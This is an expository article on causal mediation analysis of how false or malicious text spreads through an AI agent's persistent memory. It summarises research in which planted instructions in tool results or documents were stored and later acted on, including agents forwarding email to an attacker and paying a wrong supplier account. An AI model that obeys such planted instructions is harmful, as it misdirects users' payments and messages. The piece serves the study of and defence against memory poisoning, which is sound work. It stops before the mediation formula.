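# Causal mediation analysis of how corrupted inputs spread through an AI agent's memory

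## Agent memory, corrupted inputs and the terms of causal analysis

Causal mediation analysis is a family of statistical methods for dividing the effect of a cause into the part that passes through a chosen intermediate variable and the part that does not. Psychologists and epidemiologists developed it to study people. Researchers now also apply it to AI agents, which are language models that use tools to take actions such as sending email or making payments.

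Many agents keep a persistent memory, which is text stored outside the context (the text the model can read when it acts) that the agent can retrieve in later sessions. Memory lets an agent keep track of a customer's preferences or a project's history from one week to the next, but it can also preserve errors. A corrupted input is any false or malicious text that enters the agent's context. If it leads the agent to save a note in memory, the agent can act on that note long after the session ends.

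This can happen without anyone intending it. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) examined office assistants and tool-using agents with no attacker present. Memory raised the rate of violations above the no-memory baseline, and the rate kept rising as memory accumulated. Most of the measurements below still come from security research, because a planted text is much easier to trace than an accidental mistake.

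### Write, update, retrieve, act

An agent's memory works through four operations. Writing turns part of a session into a stored entry. Updating changes existing entries, for instance by merging two notes about the same customer. Retrieving selects entries and places them in the context. Acting is whatever the model then does with that context.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four triggers for writing to memory. The agent may follow an explicit instruction to remember something, follow a standing policy in its system prompt to save whatever seems relevant, compress a conversation that has grown too long, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. An explicit instruction dictates the stored text, but with the other three triggers the model decides what to keep.

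A compact notation comes from Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark in which agents work through long series of tasks. Let $M_t$ be the state of memory after session $t$, let $x_t$ be the user's request in that session, and let $\tau_t$ be the session record: the request, the agent's messages, its tool calls with their results, and the final answer. Then

$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$

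$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$

The function $U$ covers both writing and updating, and $\rho$ is retrieval. The model reads the retrieved text, $c_t$, along with the request before it acts. For a new request, the agent therefore retrieves from memory as the previous session left it.

Old text can enter the new memory state because it persists in $M_{t-1}$ or because the agent repeats it during the session, which puts it in $\tau_t$ again. Yang and colleagues left retrieved text out of the session record to prevent simple recopying, but corrupted text still spread. In 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved corrupted text, depending on the memory system, at least some of that text came from an entry that the system had created or rewritten after the first session.

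Real agents fit the notation only loosely. Dash and colleagues tested two agents, HERMES and OpenClaw. HERMES copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so its $\rho$ does not depend on the request. OpenClaw retrieves memory only when the model calls a search tool. Some agents also write to memory during a session, while MemoryDojo writes only at the end.

### A supplier notice with the wrong account

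Suppose an office agent reads a supplier's notice about a new bank account, and the account number is wrong, perhaps because of a typo or fraud. The agent stores a note with the supplier's name and the number. Three weeks later, in a new session, the user asks the agent to pay the supplier's latest invoice, and it sends the money to the wrong account.

The agent could have arrived at the same payment in three ways. It may have retrieved its note, which is the obvious explanation, or it may have looked the number up in the notice, if that is still in a folder it can search. The notice may even still be in the context if the user never closed the original conversation.

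A causal graph separates the possibilities by drawing an arrow from each cause to whatever it affects. One arrow runs from the notice to memory, because the agent writes its note from the notice. The chain continues from memory to the retrieved text, then to the context and the payment. Another chain runs from the notice to the folder, then to the context and the payment. In the open conversation, the notice reaches the context without being stored first. The user's request also has arrows, because it steers the search and affects what the agent does with the results.

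The effect that passes through memory is called the memory-mediated, or indirect, effect. The rest is the direct effect. "Direct" means only that the effect bypasses the memory state under study. It can still involve intermediate steps, as the route through the folder does.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, draw a similar graph for chat assistants, with a question, an answer and a memory state in each round of conversation. It includes an easily overlooked route, in which a wrong answer can shape the user's next question and so bring the error back. In the office example, a user who has read the agent's account of the notice might type the wrong number into the payment request.

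### The causal vocabulary

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues first used mediation analysis on language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), to study how mediators inside the model, such as neurons and attention heads, carry a sentence's influence to the model's prediction. In the analysis of agent memory, the mediator is text stored outside the model. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction.

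The terms are older, and a medical example helps explain them. A drug gives some patients a headache, and the aspirin they take for it has its own effect on the disease. The drug is the *treatment*, the variable whose effect we want to know. The patient's health is the *outcome*. Aspirin is a *mediator*, a variable that the treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome.

In the invoice case, the treatment is whether the account number in the notice is right or wrong, with the rest of the notice unchanged. The outcome is whether the agent pays a wrong account. The mediator is the state of the agent's memory just before the payment session.

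An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, whereas observation only records the value it took. Replacing the wrong notice with a correct one is an intervention on the treatment, and overwriting the stored note before the user asks for the payment is an intervention on the mediator.

A *potential outcome* is what would happen under a given setting, whether or not that setting ever occurs. Each payment session has one potential outcome under the corrupted notice and another under the clean notice. The total effect is the difference between them, averaged over many runs. For example, if the agent paid a wrong account in 40 of 100 runs after the corrupted notice and in 2 of 100 after the clean one, the total effect would be 38 percentage points.

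Half of this information is always missing for patients, because nobody can both take a drug and not take it. Vig and colleagues point out that this problem doesn't arise with a language model, since a researcher can run it on the same sentence under both conditions. Doing this with an agent takes some work, because the researcher has to restore the memory, the folder and the mailbox to the same starting state. Even then the model's output may vary from one run to the next, so the researcher usually compares two rates.

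A *confounder* is a variable that influences two others and so makes them move together without either causing the other. The choice of model is a good candidate in *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), which planted false memories in six models. On goals that involved tool use, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored the planted text in 6.5% of attempts when it managed its own memory, compared with 67% to 97% for the other five. It was also the least likely to act on planted text that was already in its context, doing so 60% of the time on related requests, compared with 79% to 89% for the others.

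If an analyst pooled the logs of all six models, sessions with a bad note would show more misbehaviour than sessions without one. Part of this gap would exist only because the model that avoids storing such notes is also slower to follow them. The choice of model confounds memory and action, so the analyst would overestimate the effect of memory.

### Why the route decides the remedy

If the stored note carried the wrong account number to the payment, the operator should correct the note and perhaps restrict what the agent may store. If the number came from the folder, correcting the note won't prevent the error, and the operator has to remove the notice itself. If the agent pays wrong accounts about as often after a clean notice, the notice was not the cause, and the operator should look at the model or the payment procedure.

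Xiao and colleagues built 144 multi-turn conversations, introduced an error into each, and later repaired different parts of the system to compare the effects. Restoring the memory state alone cut the remaining error by 70.2%. Correcting only the course of the user's questions cut it by 27.5%, and doing both cut it by 98.3%. The separate reductions add up to nearly the joint figure, so each repair seems to have removed error that the other left in place. Their main experiments tested two small models, with seven billion parameters each, in conversation, and the proportions could be quite different for an agent that makes payments.

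Finding a wrong number in an agent's memory store does not show that memory caused the agent's error. Storing a text, retrieving it and acting on it are separate events, and each can happen often while the next does not.

Yang and colleagues show this most clearly. They placed one malicious text in a tool result during the first session of each of 93 task series and followed it through five memory systems, all using GPT-5.6-Luna. The table gives their results for the basic text, before they optimised it against each system.

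| Memory system | Runs that stored the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 99% | 90% | 21% |
| Memora (facts linked to past episodes) | 98% | 86% | 20% |
| Letta (layered memory) | 99% | 65% | 15% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 61% | 57% | 8% |
| Graphiti (graph of entities and relations) | 98% | 33% | 8% |

Graphiti stored the malicious text about as reliably as A-MEM did, but the agent acted on it roughly a third as often with Graphiti. Most of that difference arises at retrieval. Graphiti keeps the full session, but a search returns short facts extracted from it. In one banking run the researchers inspected, the store held the malicious text word for word, while the retrieved facts left it out. Someone who found the text in that store and blamed it for the agent's next action would have been wrong.

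Retrieval depends on the later request. In the tool-use tasks of Pulipaka and colleagues, the system retrieved the planted memory for 94% to 98% of related requests and 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. After retrieving it, the system acted on it 60% to 89% of the time for related requests and 6% to 17% for unrelated ones. A system is therefore likely to retrieve a planted note about a supplier's bank account when the user wants to pay that supplier. At least the writing step also works outside the laboratory. When the researchers tried 25 attacks that had already succeeded on the ordinary web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, each assistant stored the false memory in 24 cases.

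Memory design affects how often a malicious instruction carries over into later sessions, even when the model stays the same. Dash and colleagues ran both of their agents on GPT-OSS-120B. HERMES stored the malicious instruction in 67% of cases, and in 65% of those it affected a later session. For OpenClaw, the figures were 34% and 17%. Multiplying the averages gives rough end-to-end rates of 43% for HERMES and 6% for OpenClaw. The gap is partly because HERMES loads its memory automatically, so a bad entry is in the context whether or not the agent searches for it.

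In OpenClaw, the texts that entered memory most often were not the most likely to change behaviour once stored. Instructions that took effect only after the user gave an ordinary affirmative reply entered memory 68% of the time, and 14% of those entries changed later behaviour. Direct commands to remember something entered memory 18% of the time, and 44% of those entries changed later behaviour.

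*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) reports the widest gap between storing a malicious rule and acting on it. The agent first read a document containing a rule about forwarding email. After two unrelated sessions, the user asked it to draft a status message. GPT-5.4 stored the rule in 40 of 40 runs but never sent anything to the attacker. It sent no email at all, because the request asked only for a draft and supplied no content for it, so the result doesn't show that the model resisted the rule. In a follow-up, the user supplied the content and asked for the message to be sent, and GPT-5.4 forwarded it to the attacker in 20 of 20 runs. The effect of a memory can thus depend entirely on what the user asks for next, and finding no effect in one kind of task is weak evidence about another.

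The content of the saved note mediates the effect, and Leong's data show why it has to be measured directly. GPT-5.6-luna called the save tool in 10 of 10 runs, but its memory never contained the attacker's address. Claude Sonnet 5 stored the address in 2 of 10 runs, both times inside a security warning. An analyst who logged only whether the agent saved something would count all of these as corrupted memories.

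In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) test whether a retrieved entry affected the agent's response. They used filters to screen what was written to memory and sorted each case into one of four outcomes: the filter blocked the entry, the agent stored it but did not retrieve it, the agent retrieved it but it did not cause the bad response, or it caused the bad response. To identify the causal cases, they removed the entry and ran the request again. When a single record contained the whole falsehood, the filters blocked 40% of cases and 26% were causal. When the record mattered only for a particular kind of later request, 47% were causal.

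None of these rates alone separates the effect that passes through memory from the effect that takes other routes. Yang et al. and Pulipaka et al. keep the original text out of later sessions, so almost any later influence has to come through memory. MemoryDojo's simulated applications keep their state between sessions, however, so an action in the first session could in principle affect later ones. Withholding the original text is a sensible way to study memory, but in an office with a searchable folder, an agent could find that text again in a later session.

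Leong left the malicious document where the agent could search for it but removed the tool that reads stored values. In the main experiment, the attack then failed completely on eight of the nine models. But in further tests on models hosted by Amazon, with the same tool removed, Mistral's mistral-large-3 still sent the email to the attacker in 39 of 40 runs, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in 22 and Z.AI's glm-5 in 13. These three models had gone back to the document and read the rule again. An operator who deletes the bad note about the supplier but leaves the notice in the folder runs the same risk.

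## Dividing an effect into a memory part and a direct part

Comparing corrupted runs with clean ones gives the total effect but doesn't show how much of it came through memory. To separate that part from the direct effect, a researcher needs mixed cases that never occur in ordinary use, such as an agent that received the correct notice but holds the memory the wrong notice would have left. Causal mediation analysis defines the memory and direct effects by comparing such cases.

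### The definitions

In the supplier example, let $a = 1$ mean that the account number in the notice is wrong and $a = 0$ that it is right. The definitions use two potential outcomes:

- $M(a)$ is the memory the agent would hold just before the payment session if it had received version $a$ of the notice. After the clean notice, this normally includes a note with the correct number.
- $Y(a, m)$ is the result if the notice were version $a$ and memory were in state $m$. It equals 1 if the agent pays a wrong account and 0 otherwise.

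The state $m$ can be anything the researcher puts in the store, including nothing. To produce $Y(1, M(0))$, the researcher gives the agent the corrupted notice and then, before the user asks for the payment, replaces the agent's memory with a copy from a run with the clean notice. The corrupted notice stays in the folder. If nobody swaps the memory, $Y(a, M(a))$ is the ordinary outcome, $Y(a)$. The symbol $E$ denotes an average over many runs, so $E[Y]$ is the rate of wrong payments.

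The *total effect* is the change in that rate when the corrupted notice replaces the clean one and memory changes along with it:

$TE = E[Y(1, M(1))] - E[Y(0, M(0))]$

The *controlled direct effect* is the change when the corrupted notice replaces the clean one but the researcher holds memory in the same chosen state in every run:

$CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m)] - E[Y(0, m)]$

Each state of memory has its own controlled direct effect. The notice may do more harm to an agent with an empty store than to one whose notes contain the correct number.

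The *natural direct effect* is the change when the corrupted notice replaces the clean one but each run keeps the memory it would have had after the clean notice:

$NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] - E[Y(0, M(0))]$

The *natural indirect effect* is the change when the notice stays clean but each run gets the memory it would have had after the corrupted notice:

$NIE = E[Y(0, M(1))] - E[Y(0, M(0))]$

Epidemiologists were the first to work on separating direct from indirect effects. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) showed that randomising the treatment is not enough to separate them, even if every patient receives both the treatment and the control in turn. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) defined these effects for causal models of any form and introduced the names "controlled" and "natural".

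Pearl illustrates the difference between natural and controlled direct effects with a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect of the drug is zero, because the patient takes no aspirin when off the drug, and the drug does nothing without it. If a doctor gave the patient aspirin both on and off the drug, the drug would work, so the controlled direct effect with aspirin is not zero.

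There is no controlled indirect effect. Researchers can block the path through memory by holding memory fixed, but they cannot block the direct path from cause to outcome this way because it contains no intermediate variable.

Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2020) point out in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* that no experiment on people can produce the mixed cases behind the natural effects. With an agent, a researcher can produce these cases by copying the memory from one run to another. Ordinary logs contain no such swaps, so using them instead requires further assumptions.

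### The supplier example in numbers

Suppose a researcher runs all four combinations and finds these rates of wrong payments (the figures are invented):

| | Memory from the clean notice | Memory from the corrupted notice |
|---|---|---|
| Clean notice | 2% | 50% |
| Corrupted notice | 12% | 55% |

The total effect is 0.55 − 0.02 = 0.53. We divide it by moving from the top left cell to the bottom right cell in two steps, changing either the notice or the memory first.

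If the notice changes first, the rate goes from 2% to 12% and then to 55%, so the direct effect is 0.10 and the mediated effect is 0.43. If memory changes first, the rate goes from 2% to 50% and then to 55%, so the mediated effect is 0.48 and the direct effect is 0.05. In both cases, the two effects add up to 0.53.

Each step corresponds to a repair. Restoring the memory to what it would have been after a clean notice, while leaving the wrong notice in the folder, cuts the rate from 55% to 12%. Correcting the notice after the agent has stored the wrong number cuts it only to 50%.

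The two divisions differ because the routes interact. The interaction is

$INT = E[Y(1, M(1))] - E[Y(0, M(1))] - E[Y(1, M(0))] + E[Y(0, M(0))]$

which here is 0.55 − 0.50 − 0.12 + 0.02 = −0.05. It is negative because the routes overlap: in some runs either one would have been enough to cause the wrong payment, so the other adds nothing. Other runs may pull the opposite way, because the agent makes the mistake only when the note and the notice agree. If either route were enough in 8% of runs and both were necessary in 3%, the interaction would still be −0.05. An average interaction near zero is therefore weak evidence that the routes act independently in each run.

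Pearl's two natural effects both start from the clean case, so in this example they are 0.10 and 0.48. Their sum, 0.58, is larger than the total effect because it counts the overlap twice. Adding the interaction of −0.05 gives the total effect, 0.53. For the memory and question routes in conversations, Xiao and colleagues measure each route from the clean case and report the interaction as a separate term, which lets readers work out both divisions.

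### Why regression coefficients are not enough

Before these definitions became common, most researchers followed a procedure that the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny popularised in 1986. It uses two regressions:

$M = i_1 + \alpha A + e_1$

$Y = i_2 + \tau A + \beta M + e_2$

Here $A$ is the treatment, $i_1$ and $i_2$ are constants, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the errors. The indirect effect is the product $\alpha\beta$, and the direct effect is $\tau$. This approach is still popular. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed mediation analyses published in top psychology and psychiatry journals between 2013 and 2018 and found that fewer than 4% of them used the causal definitions.

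But $\beta$ is a single number, and the effect of memory can depend on the notice. In the supplier example, bad memory adds 48 points to the error rate when the notice is clean and 43 points when it is corrupted. A regression on equal numbers of runs from the four cells would estimate the effect of memory as 0.455 and the effect of the notice as 0.075. These estimates add up to 0.53 but match neither division. The coefficients would also shift if one cell had more runs than the others, even though the agent had not changed.

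The error can be much larger. Suppose an agent pays a new account only if its note and the notice in the folder agree, and the four rates are 0%, 0%, 0% and 50%. The regression gives each route an effect of 0.25, although neither has any effect by itself. The causal definitions show that the routes depend on each other, because the mediated effect is 0.50 in one order and zero in the other. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives a medical example of the same pattern, in which a drug activates a protein that it needs to fight the disease.

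Kaufman, MacLehose and Kaufman (2004), in *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates*, constructed a population with no confounding, so interaction was the only possible source of error. The total effect was 0.47, and the true indirect effect was 0.16 or 0.03, depending on the order of division. Multiplying coefficients gave 0.10. Another common method, subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect, gave either 0.37 or −0.10. A negative indirect effect was impossible because the population contained nobody for whom the treatment or the mediator prevented the outcome.

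Kaufman and colleagues concluded that dividing an effect is reliable only if the treatment and the mediator never interact in any individual, and they doubted that anyone could establish this in practice. Nguyen and colleagues think the existence of two answers shows that anyone who asks how much of an effect went through the mediator is assuming the two parts are separate, and they don't see it as a weakness. For agents, their position seems more useful because a researcher who can run all four combinations can measure the average interaction and report it.

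### The share that memory carried

The *proportion mediated* is the mediated effect divided by the total effect. In the supplier example, it is 0.43/0.53, or 81%, if the notice changes first, and 0.48/0.53, or 91%, if memory changes first. Reporting only one of these figures means choosing an order without telling the reader.

Nguyen and colleagues see reasons to prefer one order for some questions. If we assume the direct route has an effect and want to know whether memory adds anything, we should change the notice first. We should change memory first if we assume the memory route has an effect and want to know whether anything bypasses it. When the aim is only to describe what happened, they recommend presenting both orders. An investigation of a wrong payment usually has this aim, so its report should say "81% or 91%, depending on the order" and give the four rates.

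*Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, a review of published studies, warns that the proportion is also unstable in samples of fewer than 500 people. More than a third of the studies reported it, 21 of them with samples that small. Experiments on agents have a similar problem. With 100 independent runs in each cell, the margin of error on the difference between 50% and 55% is about 14 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 2 points would take roughly 4,800 runs per cell.

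The proportion can also fall below zero or rise above 100% when the routes work in opposite directions. For example, the corrupted notice might look suspicious, so an agent that finds it again in the folder often stops to ask the user. The rates of wrong payments might then be 2% with everything clean, 1% with only the notice corrupted, 50% with only the memory corrupted, and 30% with both corrupted. The total effect is 0.28, and the share through memory is 104% if measured with the notice corrupted or 171% if measured with it clean. The separate effects still make sense, because the corrupted memory causes many wrong payments and the corrupted notice in the folder prevents some of them.

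The share of the effect carried by memory can also be large when the total effect is small. If corruption raises the error rate from 2.0% to 2.5%, memory might carry 90% of that increase, which is only 0.45 percentage points.

### What deleting the memory would achieve

Natural effects compare the bad memory with the memory that a clean notice would have left, which includes the correct account number. Deleting the memory would instead leave the agent with no account number, so the finding that memory carried 81% of the harm doesn't imply that deletion would remove 81% of it.

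An agent without a note may well go back to the original document for the number, as three models did in Leong's experiments. Suppose that with an empty store our agent pays a wrong account in 30% of runs after the corrupted notice and in 3% after the clean one. The controlled direct effect for empty memory is then 0.27, and deletion removes 0.53 − 0.27 = 0.26 of the total effect.

Dividing this by the total effect gives a *proportion eliminated* of 49%. *Previous antiretroviral drug use compromises standard first-line HIV therapy* reports it alongside the proportion mediated to distinguish how much harm came through drug resistance from how much doctors could prevent by dealing with it.

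After a corrupted notice, an operator can cut the rate of wrong payments from 55% to 30% by deleting the memory, or to 12% by restoring a correct note. The correct note protects the agent by making it less likely to search the folder.

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's four-way decomposition shows how the two proportions are related. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* presents a version in which the total effect is the sum of four components. The table applies them to the supplier example, with empty memory as the reference state.

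| Component | Value | Meaning in the supplier example |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | 0.27 | Effect of the notice on an agent with no memory |
| Reference interaction | −0.17 | Change in that effect when the agent has the memory left by a clean notice |
| Mediated interaction | −0.05 | Overlap between the memory route and the direct route |
| Pure indirect effect | 0.48 | Effect of the bad memory when the notice is clean |

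The controlled direct effect and the reference interaction add up to the natural direct effect of 0.10. The other two components add up to the mediated effect of 0.43. Deletion leaves only the controlled direct effect. Removing the reference interaction here means losing the protection of a correct note.

The amount that deletion removes is not an indirect effect. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states that the total effect minus the controlled direct effect has no meaningful causal interpretation as an indirect effect when the treatment and mediator interact. Suppose the agent stored nothing from the notice, but its memory contains an old instruction to check bank details in the folder before every payment. Deleting the memory removes that instruction, so the agent finds the wrong number less often. This reduces the notice's effect even though none of that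 effect passed through memory.

Controlled effects are therefore suited to planning a deletion. Natural effects are suited to explaining harm that has already happened, but they can also help with some plans. Pearl's example is a drug company that wants to know whether its drug would still work if it no longer caused headaches. The corresponding question for an agent is how much harm would remain if a corrupted notice could no longer change memory. If a safeguard replaced the wrong number with the right one before the agent saved it, the natural direct effect of 0.10 would be a good estimate of the remaining harm. If a filter only rejected the notice, the agent would have no new note, and estimating the filter's benefit would take a separate test with memory in that state.

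### Where memory ends

So far "memory" has meant the agent's notes, and the folder has been part of the direct route. The searchable folder could reasonably count as memory too, since it also keeps text between sessions. This choice changes how much of the effect is attributed to memory, even though the agent's behavior is the same.

Suppose most of the direct effect comes through the folder. When the researcher replaces both the notes and the folder with clean versions, the corrupted notice leads to a wrong payment in only 4% of runs, perhaps because the old conversation is still open. With a clean notice but corrupted notes and a corrupted folder, the rate is 54%. The total effect stays at 0.53, but the direct effect falls to 0.02 or 0.01, and the share through memory rises from 81% or 91% to 96% or 98%. The share therefore means little unless the analyst says what counts as memory.

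An analyst can also treat the notes and the folder as separate mediators, but the indirect effects through each need not add up to the effect through both together. Loh, Moerkerke and colleagues (2019) show this in *Heterogeneous Indirect Effects for Multiple Mediators using Interventional Effect Models* for interventional effects, a related family that draws mediator values at random. They attribute the difference between the sum and the joint effect to the mediators' dependence on one another. An agent that copies text from the folder into its notes creates this kind of dependence.

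The boundary can also be too narrow. If the agent saved the wrong number in two notes and the analyst treats only one of them as the mediator, the other note becomes part of the direct route. Replacing the mediator note may then change almost nothing, and the analyst could wrongly conclude that memory was harmless. Timing matters too. If the agent writes another note from the folder a week after the first session, that note belongs to the direct route when the mediator is memory at the end of that session, but to the memory route when the mediator is memory just before the payment.

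A different choice is to treat the retrieved text as the mediator instead of the whole store. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, study how to decide which memories an assistant should keep, and they separate the value of a memory into two factors:

$U(m) = P(m \text{ is retrieved}) \times U_R(m)$

The formula applies to a given request, where $m$ is a single memory and $U_R(m)$ is its effect on the answer once the system has retrieved it. If the system never retrieves a memory, deleting it doesn't change the answer, however much the memory would have mattered in the context. In their experiments, 52.2% of changes to the store left the retrieved text unchanged.

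If deleting the note has no effect, the note may therefore be harmless, or the test requests may never have led the agent to retrieve it. Swapping the retrieved text would show what the note does once the model reads it. But if one search tool covers both the notes and the folder, the retrieved text can come from either. Treating all of it as the mediator combines the two routes, so the operator can't determine from the analysis which one to repair.

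Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, draw the boundary inside the model. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) describes the standard method, which is to run the model on a corrupted prompt, restore the activity of one internal component from a clean run, and measure how much the output changes. This matches the comparison that gave 0.43 in the supplier example, where the input stays corrupted and only the mediator becomes clean. The stored note and the notice in the folder both affect the payment through the model's internal activity, so analyzing that activity does not by itself separate their effects.

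The design of some experiments determines the division in advance. Suppose the researcher wipes the context after the first session, removes the notice from the folder and ensures that only the agent's notes survive. The notice can then affect the payment only through memory, so the two rows of the table of rates are identical, each containing perhaps 2% and 50%. The direct effect and the interaction are zero, and 100% of the effect passes through memory.

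Behnam and Wang acknowledge that mediation "holds by construction" in their own experiments, in which the model sees only the retrieved memories and the question. *ConMem* (2026), a method for finding memories that mislead an assistant, has a similar design. It compares answers with and without a particular memory and withholds the earlier conversation in both cases, so it can't measure how much that conversation would have contributed.

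The total effect in such an experiment is still worth measuring, because a rise from 2% to 50% shows that memory alone can carry the error into a later session. The share of 100% adds nothing to this and should not be reported as a finding. The two mixed cases are still a useful check, because a direct effect clearly different from zero would mean that the researcher had left another route open, such as a payment template that the agent changed during the first session.

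## What must hold before logs can support the division

A researcher who can run all four combinations of notice and memory just has to count the wrong payments in each, but an auditor working after the event usually has only logs of past sessions. Suppose each record gives the version of the supplier's notice ($A$), the agent's memory just before the payment session ($M$), whether the agent paid a wrong account ($Y$), and some facts that predate the notice, such as the user's department and the model version ($X$).

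To divide the effect, the auditor needs $E[Y(1, M(0))]$, the rate of wrong payments when the agent has the corrupted notice but clean memory, a combination nobody ran. Statisticians call such a quantity *identified* if, under stated assumptions, they can calculate it from the distribution of the recorded data. Nguyen and colleagues treat identification as a separate step between defining an effect and choosing a statistical model to estimate it. If an identification assumption fails, more records or a better model can't make up for it.

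### Shared causes

In the conditions below, $\perp$ means "is independent of", and whatever follows the vertical bar is held equal. The input and the action must have no common cause outside $X$:

$Y(a, m) \perp A \mid X$

Suppose fraudsters prefer suppliers with chaotic bookkeeping. Those suppliers also misprint account numbers on their invoices, so the agent pays wrong accounts more often whatever the notice contains. Unless the auditor has recorded the quality of the bookkeeping, estimates from the logs will overstate the harm done by corrupted notices.

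The same must be true of the input and the memory:

$M(a) \perp A \mid X$

This fails if a shared accounts mailbox receives more fraudulent mail and the agent serving it has a standing instruction to save all bank details. Corrupted notices and stored account numbers then occur together partly because of the mailbox.

Finally, memory and action must have no common cause apart from the input and the facts in $X$:

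$Y(a, m) \perp M \mid A = a, X$

This is usually the hardest of the three to defend, because the agent decides what to save, and whatever influences that decision may also influence how it pays. Take only sessions that followed a corrupted notice, and suppose the stored note has no effect at all. Half of the sessions are payment-heavy, meaning that they belong to users who pay invoices all day. The agent stored the wrong number in 80% of these sessions, because bank details looked relevant there, and in 20% of the others. It paid a wrong account in 40% of the payment-heavy sessions and 10% of the others, with or without a note, because users with many invoices make it search the folder more often. For 1,000 sessions, the logs would show these wrong payments:

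| | Note stored | No note |
|---|---|---|
| Payment-heavy sessions | 160 of 400 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Other sessions | 10 of 100 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| All sessions | 170 of 500 (34%) | 80 of 500 (16%) |

An auditor who looked only at the bottom row would attribute 18 percentage points of misbehaviour to the note, although deleting the note would change nothing. Comparing sessions of the same kind gives the correct effect of zero. But the auditor can make that comparison only if the logs record the workload, and could not tell from the bottom row that the workload was missing.

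### A confounder that the notice creates

The workload existed before the notice arrived, but some confounders arise afterwards because of the notice. The division therefore also requires that the input not affect any variable $L$ that in turn affects both memory and action.

Suppose the wrong number looks odd to the agent, so it writes to the supplier to confirm it. The supplier's reply influences what the agent saves, and it also stays in the mailbox, where the agent may find it again when making the payment. The user's next question can play the same role in the conversations that Xiao and colleagues studied, since a wrong answer can change what the user asks.

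Recording the reply doesn't solve the problem. If the auditor ignores the reply, it confounds the relationship between memory and payment. If the auditor compares only sessions with the same reply, the comparison leaves out any harm the notice did by changing the reply.

*Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010) traces the difficulty to the mixed case. In that case, the payment depends on $L(1)$, the reply that would follow a corrupted notice, while the memory depends on $L(0)$, the reply that would follow a clean one. The two replies are usually related, because a careful supplier would be careful either way, but no record contains both. The next section covers the effects an analyst can still estimate.

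### Consistency

The potential outcomes also have to match what the logs record. If $A = a$, then $M = M(a)$, and if also $M = m$, then $Y = Y(a, m)$. This condition fails when one label covers different things.

Suppose the auditor codes memory as "contains the wrong number" or "does not". One note might record the number as an ordinary new account, while another gives the same number with a warning to check it before paying. Both notes get the same code, but the agent will probably treat them differently, so $Y(1, m)$ has no single value. In Leong's experiments, for example, when Claude Sonnet 5 stored the attacker's address, it placed the address inside a security warning. Summaries written by a language model make the problem worse, as a later section explains.

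Consistency also rules out interference, which occurs when one case's outcome depends on the input another case received. Agents that share a memory store can easily break this condition. An agent that received a clean notice may retrieve a wrong number that a colleague's agent saved, and the auditor would count the resulting payment as harm that occurred without corruption.

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, add that the outcome may depend on the mediator's value but not on how that value came about. An auditor also needs this condition to predict from the logs what a manual correction would do. The agent must respond to a note typed by an operator as it would to an identical note it wrote itself.

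### Positivity

Every combination that the calculation uses must be able to occur. In its general form, *positivity* has two parts, which must hold for every background $x$ found in the logs. Each version of the input must have some chance of occurring:

$0 < P(A=1 \mid X=x) < 1$

Each memory state $m$ must also have some chance of following each version:

$P(M=m \mid A=a, X=x) > 0$

The supplier example violates the second part. After a clean notice, the agent has no source for the wrong number, so the logs contain no sessions that combine a clean notice with the bad note. Without such sessions to average over, the auditor cannot estimate $E[Y(0, M(1))]$ from the logs.

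The auditor may still be able to estimate the other mixed case, $E[Y(1, M(0))]$. After a corrupted notice, the agent sometimes fails to save the new number and keeps a correct one from an earlier letter. If this happens often enough, the logs contain the data needed for the estimate. They could then support the division that changes the notice first (0.10 direct and 0.43 through memory in the earlier example), but not the one that changes memory first.

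The logs must also include cases where a corrupted input did not lead to a corrupted memory. In Leong's main experiment, GPT-5.4 stored the malicious rule in all 40 runs. Logs like these contain no such cases, so they cannot be used to separate the effect that passes through memory from the direct effect of the input.

Chatton, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?*, developed a way to check for such gaps. They point out that the mixed case $E[Y(a, M(a'))]$ needs only the mediator values that occur under $a'$. Their method uses decision trees to split the cases with input $a$ into subgroups by background, and flags any subgroup where some mediator value is rarer than a chosen threshold. It then checks the same subgroup under $a'$. If the value is just as rare there, the flag is a false alarm because the analysis doesn't need that value.

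Chatton and colleagues tried the method on survey data from 6,224 students, asking whether religious involvement mediated the effect of childhood violence on violence in later relationships. The only subgroup flagged for one mixed case was a false alarm, but the method found real gaps for the other. For example, none of the 16 exposed students aged 45 or over whose fathers had well below average education reported having no religious involvement, compared with 18% of similar unexposed students. They therefore preferred the division that used the better supported case.

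The right response to a gap depends on its cause. If a combination is possible but happens to be missing from the logs, the auditor can collect more logs or use a model that extrapolates from similar sessions. If the combination cannot occur, as with the bad note after a clean notice, Chatton and colleagues see no statistical remedy, and the auditor has to ask a different question.

### The mediation formula

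One more condition is necessary, and it is the most controversial. Called *cross-world independence*, it links the outcome under one input to the memory under the other:

$Y(a, m) \perp M(a') \mid X$, where $a \neq a'$

If this and all the earlier conditions hold, the logs identify the mixed cases through the *mediation formula*, which Pearl derived in 2001:

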